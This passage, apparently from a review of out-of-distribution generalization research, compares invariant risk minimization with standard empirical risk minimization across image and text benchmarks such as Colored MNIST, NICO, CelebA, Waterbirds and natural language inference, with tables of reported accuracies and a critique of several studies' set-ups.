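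IRM needed a lot of data, even on such simple images. With up to 5,000 training images, it had no real advantage in any of the three versions where theory favours it. The NICO task in OoD-Bench has only 3,280. The training schedule may partly explain why IRM needed so much data. IRM always made 1,000 updates of 512 images each, which is about nine passes through the largest dataset but about 100 through one of 5,000 images, enough to encourage memorisation.

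The experimenters chose the penalty weight using validation data from the training environments. With that kind of validation, IRM had no lead on Colored MNIST in DomainBed. The results probably differ because the experimenters searched only weights between 10,000 and 100,000, which ruled out a penalty too weak to matter.

Regression experiments with ten inputs gave less clear results. Under covariate shift, neither method was consistently better, again. With a hidden cause, IRM's estimate was much closer to the true weights with 50 examples (an error of 0.59 against 1.48 for ERM), but with 2,000 examples both errors were 0.07. ERM's long-run bias was small in this set-up, so IRM had little to correct.

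### Labels without noise

People label photographs by looking at them, so the picture nearly determines the label. Arjovsky and colleagues use a conversation between fictional students to argue that this gives ERM a good chance of working. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* applies the same argument to DomainBed, whose photographs have human labels. DomainBed's tests may therefore be close to covariate shift, where neither ERM nor IRM should outperform the other.

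Their second explanation is that IRM cannot help if the features of two environments barely overlap, as may happen with photographs and sketches of birds. If the features do overlap, one of the students suggests training an ERM model on each environment separately and checking whether the models disagree. Strong disagreement would point to spurious features and so to a possible gain from IRM.

The NICO task in OoD-Bench is modelled on Colored MNIST, but it has the structure of the selection version. The researchers flipped no labels and created the link between background and class by choosing how many pictures of each kind to include. The theory therefore predicts that IRM and ERM will tie, which is what Ye and colleagues measured. It does not imply that either method will do well. In the selection version of Colored MNIST, ERM classified only 76% of test images correctly after training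 on 5,000 images.

This explanation has a gap, though, because it assumes that the model can read the label from the picture without error. Suppose that the shape of a digit leaves some doubt and the colour points to the other class. The table shows the probability that the shape is nevertheless right, calculated with Bayes' rule for the selection version:

| Reliability of the shape | First training environment (10% mismatches) | Second training environment (20%) | Test environment (90%) |
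|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.96 |

In the first row, colour is irrelevant and the shift is purely covariate. The last row has the same figures as the original Colored MNIST, so a network that cannot reliably recognise the shape is in much the same position as one trained on noisy labels. On NICO, ResNet-18 misclassified about a quarter of the test pictures, so there should have been room for IRM to help, and clean labels alone do not explain why it tied with ERM.

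IRM can learn the wrong rule even when the invariant features contain all the information the input holds about the label. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call such features fully informative. They prove that, for linear classifiers, ERM and IRM can both fail in this case when the spurious features take new values at test.

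For example, suppose the shape score $s$ is +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, and the background score $b$ is either +1 or −1 in training. The rule "cow if $2s + b$ is positive" makes no mistakes in training, because the background cannot outweigh the shape. No other classifier can do better in any training environment, so the rule meets IRM's constraint if the loss is the number of mistakes. At test, a cow on unusually bright sand might have $b = -3$, which makes the sum −1, so the rule classifies the cow as a camel.

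Their remedy is an information bottleneck, an extra term that favours the representation with the lowest entropy (roughly, the least information). If the background matches the animal in 90% of pictures and both animals are equally common, $2s + b$ has an entropy of 1.47 bits and $s$ alone has 1 bit. Both predict the training labels perfectly, so the bottleneck selects $s$. This kind of failure occurs only when test backgrounds fall outside the range seen in training, so it is more relevant to NICO splits with new contexts than to the NICO split in OoD-Bench.

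In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) found that label noise makes ERM rely more on spurious features. Methods such as IRM resisted the noise better in synthetic experiments, but they did not reliably outperform ERM on real benchmarks. Qiao and Low suspect that spurious correlations harm ERM less in practice than in theory.

Grunenwald and colleagues varied the noise in their text experiments. In one set, they planted words linked to the class throughout each text and reversed the link at test. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with IRM's penalty weight at 100:

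| Task | Method | No noise | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news article | ERM | 80.7 | 64.5 | 41.0 | 30.9 |
| | IRM | 73.3 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Helpfulness of a book review | ERM | 41.2 | 24.8 | 11.2 | 6.1 |
| | IRM | 67.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Genre of a film | ERM | 51.6 | 35.0 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| | IRM | 68.5 | 71.6 | 73.3 | 73.8 |

Noise hurts ERM badly but barely affects IRM. Even without added noise, IRM leads by 26 points on book reviews and 17 on films. ERM leads only on news, where the labels are probably the easiest of the three to recognise from the text. This fits the calculation above, in which what matters is how well the model can predict the label from stable features, regardless of label quality.

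### Image benchmarks other than NICO

DomainBed is the broadest test of the prediction that IRM and ERM perform equally well on ordinary image datasets. Its published average accuracy with training-environment validation, excluding Colored MNIST, is slightly lower for IRM (68.4%) than for ERM (69.5%).

Ye and colleagues found much the same in OoD-Bench. These are their results outside NICO, in per cent accuracy with standard errors:

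| Dataset | Main kind of shift | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (four visual styles) | Diversity | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 81.1 ± 0.3 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | Diversity | 63.3 ± 0.2 | 63.0 ± 0.2 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | Diversity | 42.6 ± 0.9 | 42.0 ± 1.8 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from five hospitals) | Diversity | 94.7 ± 0.1 | 95.0 ± 0.4 |
| CelebA (portraits) | Correlation | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 85.4 ± 1.2 |
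| Colored MNIST | Correlation | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 60.2 ± 2.4 |

On the four datasets with diversity shift, IRM and ERM are never more than 0.6 points apart. This is expected, because IRM's principle offers no particular help with features that first appear at test time.

CelebA is more informative, because it is the only set of natural photographs in the table with the kind of shift that IRM was designed for. The task is to recognise blond hair. Gender predicts the answer in 96.2% of pictures in one training environment and 92.4% in the other, but has no predictive value at test time. IRM scored 1.8 points below ERM, about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, so the gap could be due to chance. ERM's own score is more telling, because it was right on 87% of test pictures, whereas a model that used only gender would be right on half. The network started from weights trained on ImageNet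 and could evidently recognise hair colour well, so IRM had little room to improve on ERM.

A recent study reports very different results for CelebA. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compared the two methods on a larger pre-trained network, ResNet-50. Their own method, eX2L, penalises a classifier for looking at the same parts of an image as a second network that predicts the background or another misleading attribute. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs:

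| Dataset | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, worst group | IRM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33.0 | 65.1 | 25.1 | 64.6 |
| Waterbirds | 62.9 | 89.2 | 23.7 | 84.4 |
| CelebA | 95.6 | 91.2 | 39.6 | 82.0 |
| Spawrious, easy | 91.0 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 86.2 |
| Spawrious, hard | 77.4 | 64.7 | 54.9 | 35.2 |

IRM beat ERM by a wide margin on Waterbirds and CelebA in Medina and colleagues' comparison, but this was not a fair test of IRM's penalty, because ERM was trained on random batches and IRM on batches drawn equally from each environment. Four other methods with very different penalties used the same sampling as IRM, and they also reached 85% to 86% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. ERM's accuracy on that group was 23.7%, far below the 60.3% and 74.9% in other published comparisons, and it varied by 21 points between runs. The difference in sampling, or simply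 a weak baseline, could account for most of the gap.

IRM's sampling did not prevent it from scoring 13 points below ERM on average on the hard version of Spawrious, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of dog breeds. In this version, each breed appears with two backgrounds in training, and the pairings change at test. If a background appears with only one breed during training, comparing environments cannot reveal that it is an unstable predictor of breed. However, the other methods that used environments scored much closer to ERM, so IRM's penalty probably caused some of the gap.

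### From artificial to natural shortcuts in language inference

Language tasks can test IRM on far more data than NICO contains. Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (2021), used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often rely on shortcuts in this task, such as associating a negation in the second sentence with contradiction, or many shared words with the second sentence following from the first.

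They moved from artificial to realistic data in three steps:

1. In a toy version, each "sentence" is one or two letters long. The first letters determine the label, a random 25% of training labels flip, and an added letter matches the final label in 80% and 90% of cases in the two training environments.
2. In the second step, they trained BERT, a pre-trained language model, on real sentence pairs with an artificial marker in front. The marker matches the label in 70% and 90% of cases.
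3. In the third, they planted nothing. A deliberately limited model, which sees only the second sentence or only features such as word overlap, identifies the examples where a natural shortcut works. Dranker and colleagues then mixed these with examples where it fails, again so that it works in 70% and 90% of cases.

The table compares the methods when the shortcut helps and when it always misleads. The figures are accuracies in per cent, except in the last row, which gives F1 scores (a measure that allows for unequal classes):

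| Shortcut | ERM, shortcut helps | IRM, shortcut helps | ERM, shortcut misleads | IRM, shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added letter | 85.3 | 75.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Artificial marker | 93.5 | 92.3 | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Wording of the second sentence | 97.4 | 91.4 | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Word overlap | 96.7 | 95.4 | 62.7 | 64.1 |

IRM's advantage over ERM shrinks from 100 points to about 4, then to 2.5, and then to 1.5, which is smaller than the variation between runs. IRM also lost more than it gained on the wording shortcut, where its score fell by 6 points on the examples the shortcut helps with.

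The second step shows why the toy result does not carry over. BERT reaches about 90% on these sentences without any marker, while the marker is right only 80% of the time. Using the sentences therefore lowers ERM's training error, and ERM still scored 79% when every marker was wrong. IRM still relied partly on the marker, since a model trained without markers scored 88.9% on the same test, more than 5 points above IRM.

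Some errors in the third step are not caused by the shortcuts. Dranker and colleagues found that human annotators also agreed less often on the examples where the wording misleads. These examples are harder, so even a model that ignored the shortcut would do worse on them.

Dranker and colleagues then varied three properties of the training data: how many examples contain the shortcut, how reliable the shortcut is and how many examples there are in total. IRM tended to do better than ERM only when all three were high. Word overlap was the hardest case because only about half the examples clearly contained that shortcut. For this shortcut, IRM beat ERM only with the largest training set, about 245,000 sentence pairs. With less data, some IRM runs scored little better than guessing, even on the training set. Such runs are easy to discard without test data, but the researchers kept them in their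 results.

IRM's gains did not extend to other tests. On two collections of difficult sentence pairs designed to expose similar weaknesses, IRM matched ERM on one and did worse on the other. The training environments varied one particular shortcut, and Dranker and colleagues suspect that the new tests contained different biases.

### Three kinds of shortcut in text classification

The experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, published in November 2026, favour IRM much more strongly. Their classifiers were only linear, which greatly limits the scope for memorisation, and they had between 70,000 and about 101,000 training texts per task. Their three kinds of shortcut correspond roughly to the cases that theory separates:

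- **Effect of the label:** The planted words match the label in 70% and 90% of training texts and never at test. A random 20% of the training labels flip first.
- **Hidden cause:** An unobserved variable influences both the recorded label and the planted word. The word reflects this variable wrongly in 1% and 10% of training texts and always at test.
- **Selection:** Nothing is planted. The experimenters choose texts so that an existing property, such as length or star rating, fits the label in 70% and 90% of training texts and never at test.

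The test accuracies in per cent, with ERM first and IRM second, were:

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the label | 11.7 and 67.2 | 41.7 and 79.8 | 14.7 and 72.8 |
| Hidden cause | 50.1 and 63.8 | 24.4 and 69.9 | 62.2 and 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 and 72.1 | 75.6 and 83.6 | 20.9 and 70.1 |

Under selection, IRM and ERM performed equally well on Colored MNIST, but IRM did clearly better here. The likely reason is again how accurately the model can predict the label. A digit's shape determines its class exactly, whereas a linear classifier can predict a film's genre only imperfectly from its description, so length remains useful evidence.

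The results for hidden-cause shortcuts are less reliable. In a preliminary search over penalty weights, ERM beat every version of IRM on these shortcuts in all 12 combinations of task and noise level, but the paper states that IRM consistently won in that search. The penalty weight was also chosen by accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed, which gives IRM information it would not have in practice.

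In their test on biographies, where gender predicts profession, the outcome depended on the strength of the stable evidence. Professional vocabulary predicts the label so well that they flipped 25% of the training labels to make gender a competitive predictor. Even then, ERM did fairly well where the professions had little in common. For the five most different pairs, such as rapper and nurse, ERM averaged 58.4% and IRM 85.3%. For the five most similar pairs, such as attorney and paralegal, ERM averaged 28.3% and IRM 72.3%.

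A final experiment used a shortcut that the language model already knew something about. In 5% of film reviews, an actor's name was replaced by that of Morgan Freeman, usually in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, usually in negative ones. The name matched the verdict every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The test mixed reviews with no inserted name, a matching name and a misleading name:

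| Method | Overall | No inserted name | Matching name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 | 75.9 | 87.0 | 57.4 |
| IRM, penalty weight 100 | 70.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 67.1 |

With this penalty weight, IRM gained almost 10 points of accuracy on reviews with misleading names but lost more than 3 points overall. It also overcorrected, classifying positive reviews about 5 points more accurately when they contained the name associated with negative reviews. A weight of 10 raised overall accuracy to 74.5%, slightly above ERM's, but removed only about a fifth of the average harm from misleading names.
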